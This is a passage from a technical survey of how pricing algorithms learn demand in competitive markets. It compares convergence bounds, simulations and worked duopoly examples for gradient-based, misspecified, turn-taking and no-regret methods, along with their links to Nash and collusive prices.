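The policy proposed in *LEGO*, short for "least-squares estimation then gradient optimization", separates experiments from earning. Each seller knows that it will sell for T periods and proceeds as follows:

1. For a number of periods proportional to √T, it draws its price at random. Sellers don't have to agree on how long this lasts or on how they draw their prices.
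2. It fits a linear demand curve to its own sales and everyone's prices by least squares.
3. In every later period it moves its price a little in the direction that should raise its revenue:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \frac{\zeta}{t}\left(y_t - \hat\beta\, p_t\right) .$$

Here $y_t$ is the seller's sales in period t, ζ is a constant that sets the step size, and $\hat\beta$ estimates the seller's own-price sensitivity β, the number of units it loses when it raises its price by 1. The bracket estimates the slope of revenue, which is the gain on units still sold minus the loss from buyers who leave. If both sellers in the duopoly charge 8, each sells 10.4, the bracket is 2.4, and both raise their prices. At 10 each sells 10, the bracket is zero, and they stop changing their prices.

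The third step does not use the estimates of base demand or of rivals' effects, because current sales already reflect both. The only estimate it uses is $\hat\beta$, which the seller never revises. If both sellers in the duopoly estimate it at 0.9 instead of 1, their prices settle at 10.9 instead of 10. If both estimate it at 1.1, their prices settle at 9.2.

A longer experiment makes such errors smaller, but the revenue lost during the experiment is proportional to its length, τ. The squared error in $\hat\beta$ falls like 1/τ and reduces revenue in all the remaining periods, which adds a loss proportional to T/τ. The total loss is smallest when τ is proportional to √T. Simulations in *LEGO* support this. When τ was proportional to √T, total regret, measured against the best price in each period, grew roughly like $T^{0.5}$. It grew like $T^{0.59}$ to $T^{0.65}$ when τ was proportional to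 $T^{1/3}$, and like $T^{0.66}$ when τ was proportional to $T^{2/3}$.

### From error bounds to waiting times

*LEGO* assumes two-sided diagonal dominance, which limits both the effect of rivals' prices on a seller and the seller's effect on its rivals. If every seller follows the policy, the expected total squared distance from the Nash prices after T periods is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i}(p_i - p_i^*)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{n^2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

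for some constant C. One factor of n comes from adding up n sellers. The other comes from the fit, in which each seller estimates n + 1 numbers at once.

If each seller already knows its own β, it can skip the experiment and take gradient steps from the start, which improves the bound to order n/T. These sellers still know nothing about rivals' demand, rivals' future prices or how rivals' prices affect them. *LEGO* concludes that the main difficulty is a seller's ignorance of its own price sensitivity, and that ignorance of its rivals adds comparatively little.

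Dividing by n gives the average squared error per seller, which is n/√T when β is unknown and 1/T when it is known. To hold that average fixed as sellers are added, T has to grow like n² when β is unknown and doesn't have to grow when it is known. But the average can be small even if one seller's price is far off. Holding the total error fixed prevents this, but requires T to grow like n⁴ when β is unknown and like n when it is known. The table shows how many times larger T has to be under these bounds than with two sellers.

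| Sellers | β unknown, fixed average error | β unknown, fixed total error | β known, fixed average error | β known, fixed total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 39 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 625 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 6,250,000 | 1 | 50 |

When β is unknown, if two sellers needed 1,000 hourly periods, or six weeks, to reach a given average error, ten sellers would need nearly three years. Halving the typical price error means quartering the squared error, which takes 16 times as many periods when β is unknown and 4 times as many when it is known.

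### How loose the bounds are

These waiting times come from upper bounds on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller. With the settings of the ten-seller simulation in *LEGO*, which uses steps of 1/(2t) and uniformly random experiments, the printed formula guarantees only that the total squared distance is below about 2,000 after a million periods. Prices in that simulation lie between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 10, and the simulated distance was below 0.01.

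The growth with n is also uncertain, and could be faster or slower than n². The n² rate is derived by treating the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of the experimental prices' average products as constants. If sellers draw prices independently around a positive average, the smallest eigenvalue shrinks like 1/n and the largest grows like n, so the bound grows like n⁵. A seller can restore n² by subtracting each price's average before fitting the demand curve.

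But a simpler estimate might remove most of the growth. The gradient steps use only β, and a seller that draws its price independently of everyone else's can estimate β by comparing its sales at its own high and low prices. Rivals' price changes then act as extra noise, which own-price dominance bounds. This leaves two unknowns instead of n + 1. Putting the resulting error into the convergence argument in *LEGO* gives a bound of order n/√T, so the time needed for a fixed average error would not grow with n. The n² may therefore come more from the estimation method than from competition.

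The simulations do not establish how the time needed to reach Nash prices grows with the number of sellers. *LEGO* simulated markets of 2, 5 and 10 sellers 800 times each, over horizons of up to a million periods. Prices approached the Nash prices in markets of every size, and took longer with more sellers. But the reported distance from the Nash prices is a total across sellers, so it is five times as large with ten sellers as with two even if each seller's price is equally close. Rivals' prices also had more influence in the larger markets, where their combined effect on a seller's demand could reach 3, compared with at most 1 in the two-seller markets. The effect of a seller's own price was 10 to 12.

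### Experimenting without a separate phase

Few businesses would want to charge random prices for weeks. Bracale and colleagues propose a policy that has no separate experiment. It applies to what they call generalized linear demand, where a seller's expected sales are an increasing function of a weighted sum of all sellers' prices. Each seller knows its own function but not the weights. The model covers linear demand, as well as markets where one visitor arrives each period and either buys or doesn't.

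In each period, every seller re-estimates its weights from all its past data. Given its rivals' latest prices, it then picks the price that maximizes estimated revenue plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is largest for prices at which past data predict sales poorly. If all prices have been moving together, a price that breaks the pattern gets a large bonus, so the rule produces the independent price variation that was missing. As data accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the seller's choice approaches its best response.

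Assuming that best responses are a contraction, Bracale and colleagues prove that the sellers' total squared distance from the Nash prices, averaged over all T periods, is at most of order n²/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. The waiting time for a fixed average error per seller therefore grows at most like n² here too, up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether the n² is necessary and report no simulations.

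This is convergence in the weaker sense that Shi and Zhang use, so prices can still be far from equilibrium in a small share of periods, including the last. Sellers don't have to experiment at the start, but they have no guarantee about where prices end. Bracale and colleagues explain that without random experiments, a seller's estimates improve only for the combinations of price changes that the market has tried, so their result gives no convergence rate for the final prices.

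The policy also takes more computing as the market grows. Each seller needs on the order of n² operations per period, so the whole market needs on the order of n³. For 100 sellers that is about a million operations per period, so the number of trading periods limits the policy much more than computing time does.

### Demand curves of unknown shape

A seller may not know the shape of its curve either. Bracale and colleagues designed a method for this case that requires only that the curve rises and is s-concave, for a value of s that the seller knows. For positive s, this means that the curve raised to the power s is concave, so s = 1 is ordinary concavity. The case s = 0 is defined as log-concavity.

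All sellers begin with a random-pricing phase of the same length, proportional to $T^{\xi}$ for some ξ between 0 and 1. Each uses the first part of its data to estimate the weights on prices and the rest to estimate the curve. It then best responds to rivals' previous prices, using these estimates until the end. The best responses themselves converge quickly, because the method requires them to be a contraction. What remains is the estimation error, which gives a total squared distance of at most order

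$$n^{3/2}\, T^{-2\xi/5} ,$$

again apart from logarithms.

A larger ξ makes the final prices more accurate but prolongs the experiment. Bracale and colleagues find that ξ = 5/7 gives the best bound on regret. Over a million periods, with a proportionality constant of 1, sellers would set random prices for about 19,000 periods, compared with 1,000 under the √T rule.

At ξ = 5/7, the time needed for a fixed average error grows like $n^{7/4}$, slightly slower than the n² for linear demand. Doubling the number of sellers multiplies the time by 3.4 instead of 4. But halving the typical price error takes 128 times as many periods, compared with 16 for linear demand, so not knowing the curve's shape mainly makes it slower to improve accuracy. The lower power of n comes from a different proof with differently scaled parameters, so it is not evidence that sellers in large markets learn unknown curves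 more easily than linear ones.

Bracale and colleagues simulated markets with 2, 4 and 6 sellers over 100 to 3,200 periods, repeating each run 30 times. They varied the contraction factor from near 0 to near 1. Prices approached equilibrium faster than the bound guarantees. Their proof requires experimental prices to follow a distribution with no upper or lower limit, such as the normal, which can produce prices outside a seller's permitted range. In practice, a seller would choose a spread narrow enough that this almost never happens.

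### Taking turns to experiment

*Competitive Demand Learning* (Yang, Lee and Chen, 2020) deals with collinearity by having the sellers coordinate. The algorithm works in stages. All sellers first hold their prices fixed for I periods. Then each seller in turn raises its price slightly for I periods while the others keep theirs fixed.

Suppose both sellers in the worked duopoly charge 8, so each sells 10.4 on average. If A raises its price to 8.5, its average sales fall to 9.9 and B's rise to 10.8. A learns that its sales fall by 1 per unit increase in its own price, and B learns that its sales rise by 0.8 per unit increase in A's price. When B changes its price in turn, they learn how B's price affects each seller's sales. Averaging sales over I periods reduces the noise in these estimates.

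At the end of the stage, the sellers share their fitted demand curves and move to the Nash prices these curves imply. The next stage starts from those prices, with a larger I and a smaller test increase. Real demand need not be linear, because each stage fits a straight line only to prices close to the current ones and discards older data. However, the convergence proof requires a contraction and products that are substitutes.

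The bound on total squared distance is of order n²/√I, where I is the number of periods in one turn. This resembles the bound in *LEGO*, but each stage has n + 1 turns. For a fixed average error, I has to grow like n², so the total number of periods grows like n³. Sellers who experiment simultaneously and at random avoid the extra factor of n because they all learn something from every period.

Another drawback of coordination is that sellers that know everyone's demand curve can compute the prices that maximize joint profit as easily as the Nash prices, and only the algorithm's instructions keep them at the Nash prices. *LEGO* also expresses doubt that anyone could make competitors follow a common schedule of experiments and share what they learn about their sales.

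The simulations by Yang and colleagues show most clearly how learning slows as sellers are added. They used logit demand and drew 100 sets of parameters. The table shows how far the sellers' revenue fell short, on average, of what each would have earned by best responding in every period. In the runs shown, the standard deviation of the noise was 10% of average demand.

| Sellers | After 100 periods | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
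|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

These figures show sellers earning a smaller fraction of the optimum as their number rises, although the paper's text states the opposite. The figures fit the paper's theory better. Yang and colleagues prove that the shortfall per period is at most proportional to n/√T, so going from two sellers to five should multiply it by up to 2.5. In the simulations it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. These are losses in revenue, not errors in price, and five sellers is still a small market.

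### The methods side by side

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. The last column gives the growth in total periods that the bounds imply when the average squared error per seller is held fixed.

| Method | What a seller knows about its demand | Coordination | Bound on total squared distance | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prices, then gradient steps | It is linear | None | n²/√T | n² |
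| Gradient steps only | It is linear, and β | None | n/T | No growth with n |
| Optimistic pricing | Shape of the curve | None | n²/√T, averaged over time | n² |
| Curve fitting, then best responses | The curve rises and is s-concave | Experiments of equal length | n^(3/2)/T^(2/7) | n^(7/4) |
| Turn-taking | It is smooth | Shared schedule and estimates | n²/√I | n³ |

All these results assume that demand doesn't change. The bounds allow learning to take years even with ten sellers. If it does, buyers' tastes will probably change before it finishes, and a seller that stopped experimenting early would be using an outdated estimate of demand.

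### When only some sellers follow the policy

The convergence results in *LEGO* require every seller to use the policy, and the paper leaves markets where only some sellers use it to future work. Even when rivals use other policies, a seller can still learn its own demand if its own experiments are random enough. Its gradient steps then move its price towards its best response to whatever the rivals do. If B in the duopoly permanently holds its price at 30, A moves towards 18, and the market never reaches the Nash price of 10. Prices converge to equilibrium only if the other sellers also end up best responding.

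A seller following the policy also reacts slowly to late changes, because its steps shrink over time. If ζ is 1 and B permanently changes its price after 10,000 periods, A needs about another 10,000 periods to close three quarters of the gap to its new best response. Larger steps would speed this up, and in the simulations in *LEGO*, steps that shrank like 1/√t worked about as well as steps that shrank like 1/t.

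Bracale and colleagues warn that if some sellers switch to other learning rules, the interaction could lead to collusive prices, though they don't analyse such a case.

Yang and colleagues analyse one kind of mixed market, in which some sellers already know their demand and don't experiment. The others still take turns experimenting, and leave the informed sellers' prices out of the demand curves they fit. This does no harm within a stage, because the informed sellers hold their prices fixed and the effect of those prices becomes part of the base demand. Prices still converge to the Nash prices, and the learners' revenue losses depend on the number of learners rather than the total number of sellers.

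The simulations agree closely. With five sellers, 10% noise and 1,000 periods, sellers earned 91.7% of the optimum on average when all five had to learn. When only two had to learn, those two earned 97.5%, almost exactly what sellers earned in a market of two. The three informed sellers earned 99.6%, because they too had to keep their prices fixed during each stage and change them on the common schedule. A rival that changed its price at other times would disrupt the learning sellers' price experiments, and the proof does not cover that case.

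## Learning that ignores rivals' prices

A simpler method than the one in the previous section leaves rivals' prices out of the demand curve. Each seller fits a curve relating its sales to its own price alone, as a monopolist would. It then charges the most profitable price on that curve, adds the result to its data and fits the curve again. This method can lead to the Nash price, the price that maximizes joint profit, or many prices in between, depending mostly on whether the sellers' prices moved together in the data.

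### Prices that move together

In the duopoly example, each seller sells 12 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price. Suppose A and B both test prices of 9 and 11, and happen to charge the same price in each period. A sells 10.2 units at 9 and 9.8 at 11, so it estimates that raising its price by 2 reduces its sales by 0.4 units. If A alone had raised its price, its sales would have fallen by 2 units, but B's increase sent buyers to A and offset 1.6 units of that loss.

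As in the previous section, A and B therefore both fit the curve 12 − 0.2p and charge the joint-profit price of 30. Each then sells 6 units, as its fitted curve predicts, so neither changes its price.

Usually prices are only partly linked. Let r be the amount by which B's price tends to be higher, in A's data, when A's own price is higher by 1. A then estimates its own-price effect as 1 − 0.8r instead of 1, an error that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. If both sellers have the same r and the same average price, their prices can rest at

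$$p = \frac{12}{1.2 - 0.8r} .$$

| r | Estimated own-price effect | Resting price |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 30 |

The formula also holds for n sellers if rivals share the effect of 0.8 equally and r is averaged over them. With more sellers, r can still reach 1, but it can't fall below −1/(n − 1), because three or more prices can't all move opposite to one another. The lowest resting price therefore rises from 6 with two sellers to 9.3 with ten and 9.9 with 100, while the highest stays at 30. With many sellers, ignoring rivals' prices can push a common price far above the Nash price but only slightly below it.

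### What the sellers already know

Alan Kirman opened this line of research in 1975 with *Learning by Firms about Demand Conditions*. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt built on it in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (2015). Some practitioners had hoped that a monopolist's model would pick up the effects of competition because its data come from a competitive market. Cooper and colleagues studied two sellers who use such models and do not deliberately test prices. They found that, depending on the setting, prices can converge to the Nash price, to the price that maximizes joint profit, or to one of many possible limits that depend on the starting data.

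Simple algebra in the worked duopoly produces all three outcomes, according to which numbers the sellers know in advance.

If each seller knows its own-price effect of 1 and estimates only its base demand, it counts the effect of its rival's price as part of that base. Its estimate is 12 plus 0.8 times the rival's average past price, so it best responds to that average, and prices converge to 10. Convergence is slow because old prices count as much as new ones in the average. Cutting the error in the average a thousandfold takes about 120,000 periods, compared with eight rounds when sellers respond to the latest price. The number of periods is the same for any number of sellers n if the 0.8 effect is split equally among rivals and all sellers start at the same price.

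If each seller instead knows the base demand of 12 and estimates how its own price affects its sales, the sellers end up charging the joint-profit price. At any common price p, each sells 12 − 0.2p, so each estimates the effect as 0.2 and charges 30.

If the sellers know neither number, the prices they settle on depend on the prices they charged earlier. Suppose A charges 16, 15 and 14 in the first three periods while B charges 15, 16 and 14. A sells 8, 9.8 and 9.2 units, and the line that best fits these points is 18 − 0.6p. B's data give the same line. The most profitable price on that line is 15, so both charge 15, sell the 9 units that the line predicts, and stay at that price. A could earn 144 by cutting its price to 12, but it doesn't because its fitted line predicts only 129.6, less than the 135 it earns now. Both sellers earn more than the Nash profit of 100, which fits another finding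 by Cooper and colleagues, that sellers can earn more with the wrong model than at the Nash equilibrium.

### Starting from independent random prices

A history that freezes prices at 15 shows that such an outcome can last, but not that it is likely. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that start with ordinary data. In its model, n identical sellers face linear demand. For the first K periods, each seller independently draws random prices around its own average. For the next T periods, each fits a line to all its own past prices and sales and charges the price that is best according to that line.

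Since the random prices are independent, r starts at zero. If it stayed there, the sellers should behave like those who know their own-price effect, and drift to the Nash price. But the drift makes their prices move together. For example, if all sellers begin above their best responses, they all cut their prices, which creates a positive correlation in every seller's data.

Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation persists. When K and T are large, two equations describe the data:

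$$\frac{dU_i}{d\tau} = \frac{P_i - U_i}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dV_{ij}}{d\tau} = (P_i - U_i)(P_j - U_j) .$$

Here $P_i$ is seller i's current price, $U_i$ is its average price so far, and $V_{ij}$ is the accumulated covariance between the prices of sellers i and j. This covariance grows whenever both sellers price above, or both price below, their own past averages. Time τ equals (K + t)/K after t periods.

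Suppose every seller's price is below its past average, so all the averages are falling. To rise above its average, a seller's price would first have to equal it. At that moment the seller's estimated own-price effect would stop changing, and its fitted curve would change only because its rivals' average prices were falling. Those falling averages reduce the seller's sales and so push its price down. No seller's price can therefore be the first to rise above its average, and the covariance keeps growing.

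The main theorem holds for any number of sellers. If every seller's average test price is above its best response to its rivals' average test prices, all later prices are above the Nash price. If every seller's average is below its best response, prices also end up above the Nash price, but only after some time. Starting low can lead to higher prices than starting moderately high. In one duopoly, each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, so the Nash price is 0.667 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1. With very small test variations and a long horizon, two sellers who start around 0.8 end at 0.8, while two who start around 0.6 rise together to 1.

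The proof caps prices at the level where a seller would sell nothing if its rivals gave their products away. In the worked duopoly, that cap is 12, so the theorem covers only a small part of the range between 10 and 30.

For two sellers, Baek and colleagues prove that at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages meet one of the theorem's two conditions. They also prove that from any other start, prices converge to a pair that meets one of the conditions or lies on the boundary of one. If the sellers then ran new random tests around those prices, the next round of learning would end with prices above Nash, except in boundary cases such as the Nash price itself.

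Whether more sellers make high prices more likely depends on how they start. If sellers chose their starting averages independently over the whole price range, the chance of meeting a condition would shrink exponentially with n. Sellers in one market probably start closer together. If two sellers' averages set a band and all the others fall within it, the guaranteed chance of high prices rises slightly with n, from 37.5% with two sellers to 42.2% with ten when the cross-price effect is half the own-price effect. In simulations with ten sellers, high prices were more common than this guarantee suggests. About 79% of the starting bands led to an average price above Nash, and the lowest average was 0.652, just below the Nash price of 0.667.

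The theorem gives no bound on the time needed. But the unit of time in the equations is the length of the random phase, so doubling that phase doubles the time to reach a given price. In 2,500 runs, each with 100 random periods and 9,900 pricing periods, sellers started at 0.66, just under the Nash price. Prices stayed near Nash in roughly a quarter of the runs and went close to the joint-profit price in the rest.

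The largest simulation used 801 rental homes in Boston, each treated as a separate seller, with logit demand. Most rents ended above the Nash level across a wide range of starting points, and most of the rise came within 50 pricing periods. Rents that would maximize joint profit were about 25% above Nash. The simulation assumes that Boston's actual rents are the Nash prices, so it cannot show whether those rents are already too high. It does show that the effect occurs with hundreds of unequal sellers and doesn't need thousands of periods.

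### Sellers that never stop testing

Baek and colleagues' sellers stop testing after the first phase, but those in Wu and Zeevi's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) keep testing. Each of Wu and Zeevi's sellers adds a small, independent random amount to the price it estimates is best, and still fits its curve to all its past data.

With any number of sellers, if they reduce these tests quickly enough, each seller's average price converges, but the limit differs from run to run. In simulated duopolies where both sellers reduced their tests at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price, some of them near the price that maximizes joint profit. When one seller tested much more than the other, final prices clustered around the Nash price.

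The seller that tests prices most gains an advantage. Its own price variation is much larger than the variation it shares with its rivals, so its estimate becomes correct and it learns to best respond. The other sellers' estimates remain biased, and they generally keep losing profit as a result. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to test more than its rivals, until all of them test at a constant rate forever.

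Constant testing removes the bias. Independent variation keeps accumulating in each seller's data, while the common movement fades as prices settle, so r falls towards zero. Wu and Zeevi prove convergence to the Nash price for any n if the tests are strong enough relative to the influence of rivals' prices. Under the most favourable version of this condition, the total profit lost to learning grows only with the logarithm of time. In simulations with 3, 5 and 10 sellers, the condition failed by a factor of 10 to 100, yet the loss per period still fell in proportion to 1/t, so the condition is evidently far stricter than necessary.

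Wu and Zeevi do not state how the convergence rate depends on the number of sellers, n. But a seller that ignores its rivals estimates only two numbers, however many rivals it has, while one that includes them all estimates n + 1. If the rivals' combined effect stays bounded, the convergence condition need not become harder to meet as sellers are added.

Old data can still delay convergence for years. Suppose A and B have 100 periods of data in which their prices moved in lockstep with a variance of 1, and they then add independent tests with a variance of 0.25. Ignoring random variation, r is at least 0.5 after another 400 periods, enough to support a price of 15. Bringing r down to 0.01, where the resting price is 10.07, takes at least 40,000 periods, or more than four years of hourly prices.

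### Two-price experiments and conjectural variations

The assumption that sellers test prices independently is a strong one when they use the same software. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, note that limits on how often Amazon's systems accept requests lead repricing programs to change prices in periodic batches. One program may also update many clients' prices on the same schedule. Their model allows n sellers, curved demand and test prices that move together.

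Each seller holds a central price for a batch of periods and tests prices near it, for example by switching between that price and a slightly higher one. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone, including any rivals' prices it can see, which may be all, some or none of them. Finally, it moves its central price part or all of the way to the price that looks best.

Light and Wang prove that prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium. Economists have used this idea since the 1920s to describe sellers who expect rivals to react. Let $A_{ij}$ be the amount by which seller i expects rival j's price to rise when it raises its own by 1. Prices are in equilibrium when no seller expects to gain from a small change, given these expected reactions:

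$$q_i + p_i\left(\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j}\right) = 0 .$$

If every $A_{ij}$ is zero, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Light and Wang's sellers have no such expectations and may not even know who their rivals are, but their biased estimates lead them to the prices that sellers with those expectations would choose.

When sellers see no rivals' prices and test two prices each, $A_{ij}$ is the chance that j charges its higher price when i does, minus the chance that j does so when i charges its lower price. Suppose A and B use a shared program that is in a "high" state half the time. Each charges its higher price with probability 0.8 in that state and 0.2 otherwise. Then B charges its higher price in 68% of the periods when A does and in 32% of the others, so $A_{ij}$ is 0.36. Using this value for r in the earlier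 formula gives an equilibrium price of about 13.2.

Adding sellers weakens this effect if they use different programs. With 100 sellers who share the effect of 0.8 equally, the price is still 13.2 if they all use one program. If ten independent programs each serve ten sellers, the price is only 10.2, because most of a seller's rivals test independently of it.

Prices return to the Nash equilibrium if sellers test prices independently or if each seller sees every rival's price. Light and Wang's tests shrink over time, which in Wu and Zeevi's model could leave prices stuck away from equilibrium. The results probably differ because of the data each seller keeps. A seller that fits only data from the latest batch, during which central prices stay fixed, never mistakes an earlier drift in all sellers' prices for the effect of its own price.

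When sellers see only some of their rivals' prices, prices can fall below the Nash level. Suppose small sellers track a market leader but not one another. All their price tests may be positively correlated, but after each small seller accounts for the leader's price, the remaining price movements of the other small sellers can be opposite to its own. The corresponding $A_{ij}$ are then negative, so each small seller overestimates how many buyers it would lose by raising its price.

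The proof requires a stability condition, which in the worked duopoly is $A_{ij}$ < 0.5. Above that level, sellers who move all the way to their new best price overshoot, and any gap between their prices widens. Smaller moves prevent this, and even at $A_{ij}$ = 1 the gap shrinks if sellers move less than 40% of the way. For logit demand with equal price sensitivity and independent tests, the condition holds if no seller's share reaches 60%.

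Light and Wang also prove that the mean squared price error falls in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, as it does in *LEGO* when sellers must learn their own price sensitivity. Their bound applies to a market of fixed size. They state that it does not imply any particular growth in the time needed as n increases, because that would depend on how demand, visibility and the correlation of tests change as sellers join.

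### Would a sensible seller ignore its rivals?

A seller stuck at 15 in the worked duopoly could raise its profit from 135 to 144 by learning its true demand. This suggests that sensible sellers would soon stop using rules that ignore rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi formalize this objection by letting each seller choose whether to include rivals' prices in its model. They conclude that including them is always the better choice. The only equilibrium of this game has all sellers including them, and prices then converge to Nash.

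The argument assumes that sellers who ignore their rivals never stop testing prices. In one simulated duopoly, such a seller earned 3.09 per period, while its better-informed rival earned the Nash revenue of 3.19. The whole gap of about 3% was revenue lost to testing. If both sellers stopped testing early, they might earn more than the Nash revenue, as in Baek and colleagues' model, although either could then gain by modelling the other.

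A 3% loss may also be less than the cost of tracking every rival. Light and Wang note that an Amazon seller may compete with sellers on other platforms and with local shops, and may not know which of them matter most to its buyers. Cooper and colleagues report that models used in practice often leave out competitors' decisions, and Baek and colleagues say that businesses commonly fit a curve to their own sales. None of them measures how common the practice is, but the objection shows only what sellers would gain by switching. Many may never discover that their demand curve is wrong, because sales at a resting price keep matching its predictions.

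## No-regret learning and the limits of learning from profits alone

A seller can also set prices without a demand curve by keeping a score for each price, raising the scores of prices that do well, and charging high-scoring prices more often. Many such programs are no-regret algorithms, which guarantee that the seller's regret per period shrinks to zero whatever its rivals do. Whether this brings the market to Nash prices depends on how buyers respond to prices and which kind of regret shrinks.

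### Regret, swap regret and mean-based rules

The usual benchmark for regret is the best single price in hindsight. When A and B alternate together between 8 and 12, as in the earlier example, each earns 99.2 on average. If A had charged 10 throughout, it would have earned 100 against the same prices from B, so its regret is 0.8 per period.

Swap regret uses a stricter benchmark that lets the seller replace each price it used with a different one. A could have charged 9.2 whenever it charged 8, and 10.8 whenever it charged 12. These swaps would have earned it 100.64 on average, so its swap regret is 1.44. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is also a no-regret algorithm, but many no-regret algorithms have lasting swap regret.

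An algorithm is mean-based if it rarely charges a price whose average profit against the rivals' past prices is clearly lower than another price's. Formally, if the gap exceeds a margin γ, the algorithm charges the less profitable price with probability at most γ, where γ falls to zero over time.

The multiplicative-weights algorithm is both no-regret and mean-based. Suppose two sellers, A and B, have no costs and compete in Bertrand's market for one unit of demand, and buyers will pay up to 1. A can charge 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and gives each price a starting weight of 1. After each period, A multiplies each weight by 1 plus the profit that price would have earned, then picks prices with probabilities proportional to their weights. The table shows what happens if B charges 0.75.

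| Price | Profit against 0.75 | Weight after 1 period | Probability after 1 period | Probability after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 24% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 29% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 27% | 26% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 20% | 1% |

With k possible prices and suitably small multipliers, total regret over T periods grows only like √(T log k).

This update requires A to know what every price would have earned. With bandit feedback, A sees only the profit from the price it charged. Exp3, the standard bandit version, divides that profit by the probability that A would choose that price. If A had a 1 in 4 chance of charging 0.5 and earned 0.5, it estimates a profit of 2 for that price and 0 for the others. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, which raises the regret bound by a factor of √k.

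### High prices without regret

If no seller has regret, the record of prices approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of prices under which no seller would earn more by switching to one fixed price. If no seller has swap regret, the record approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain by replacing any of its prices with another. Both definitions allow sellers' prices to move together, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each seller chooses independently.

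In Bertrand's market, prices that move together can stay high without causing regret. Suppose n sellers always charge the same price as one another, and this common price exceeds x in a share r/x of periods, for any x between r and 1. A seller that switched to a fixed price of x would win the whole market in those periods and earn r on average, whichever x it chose. If it doesn't switch, it earns an nth of the average price, which is r(1 + ln(1/r))/n. It has no regret as long as r is at most $e^{-(n-1)}$, and at that limit the average price is

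$$n\,e^{-(n-1)} .$$

This is 0.74 with two sellers, 0.41 with three, 0.09 with five and 0.001 with ten. No coarse correlated equilibrium of this market has a higher average price, because each seller must earn at least as much as it would with its best fixed price. Under the no-regret property alone, the average price can therefore be almost three quarters of the monopoly price with two sellers, but must be close to cost with ten.

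Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that such equilibria exist in Bertrand's market, so low regret alone does not rule them out. This does not mean that commonly used algorithms reach them.

Low swap regret does rule them out. In the example, a seller that cut every price slightly would have won the whole market in every period, multiplying its profit by n. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed swap regret as a test of whether a pricing algorithm behaves competitively. They and, separately, Chassang and Ortner proved, in a model more general than Bertrand's, that if both sellers in a duopoly have vanishing swap regret, the average price converges to the competitive price.

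### Markets where low regret is enough

In other markets, ordinary low regret is enough. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav proved in 2009 that average play converges to a Nash equilibrium in games they call socially concave. In these games, some weighted sum of the players' payoffs is concave in everyone's actions together, and each player's payoff is convex in the others' actions.

The proof compares the prices sellers charged over time with the averages of those prices. Because each seller's profit is convex in its rivals' prices, a fixed price earns at least as much on average against the rivals' varying prices as it would against their average prices. Because total profit is concave, it is at least as high at the average prices as the average total profit the sellers actually earned. So if some seller could gain much by deviating from the average prices, at least one seller must have substantial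 regret. The worked duopoly meets both conditions, since each seller's profit is linear in its rival's price and joint profit is concave.

Prices can keep cycling even if their averages converge, but with linear demand and own-price dominance, low regret limits the cycling too. If n identical sellers have own-price effect b and cross-price effect d, seller i's regret per period is

$$b\,(\bar p_i - \mathrm{BR}_i)^2 + b\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i) - d\sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j) ,$$

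where $\bar p_i$ is its average price and $\mathrm{BR}_i$ its best response to the rivals' average prices. Prices that move together reduce regret through the last term. But summed over all sellers, the covariances are at most n − 1 times the variances, and own-price dominance makes b larger than (n − 1)d. Lasting variation in prices therefore always leaves some regret.

In the worked duopoly, the average squared distance from the Nash price is at most five times the average regret. Alternating between prices of 8 and 12 reaches this limit, with a squared distance of 4 and a regret of 0.8. The factor is still five with 1,000 sellers if they share the total effect of 0.8 equally. A no-regret guarantee also doesn't depend on the number of rivals, so the number of periods needed for a given average error doesn't grow with the number of sellers. This is convergence in Shi and Zhang's weak sense,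 which allows occasional large departures from the Nash price.

In Cournot's model, if price falls linearly with total output and unit costs are constant, the sellers' total regret equals the variance of total output plus the sum of the squared gaps between each seller's average output and its best response to the others' average output. Low regret therefore brings the market price to its Nash level for any n, even though simultaneous best responses diverge with four or more sellers. Individual outputs may still keep changing. For example, if the price is 12 minus total output and costs are zero, two sellers can alternate between 3 and 5, with one producing 3 whenever the other produces 5. Total output is then always 8, the price stays at its Nash level of 4, and neither seller has any regret. Nadav and Piliouras also concluded that low regret leads a Cournot market to its Nash equilibrium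 but can leave sellers in Bertrand's market with lasting profits.

### Sellers that follow the record

Mean-based sellers reach competitive prices even in Bertrand's market. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove this for two sellers who can charge 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and who see each other's prices. Both use mean-based no-regret algorithms tuned to a horizon of T periods. After a number of periods of order

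$$k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k} ,$$

both charge competitive prices with a probability that approaches one as T grows, whatever their initial behaviour.

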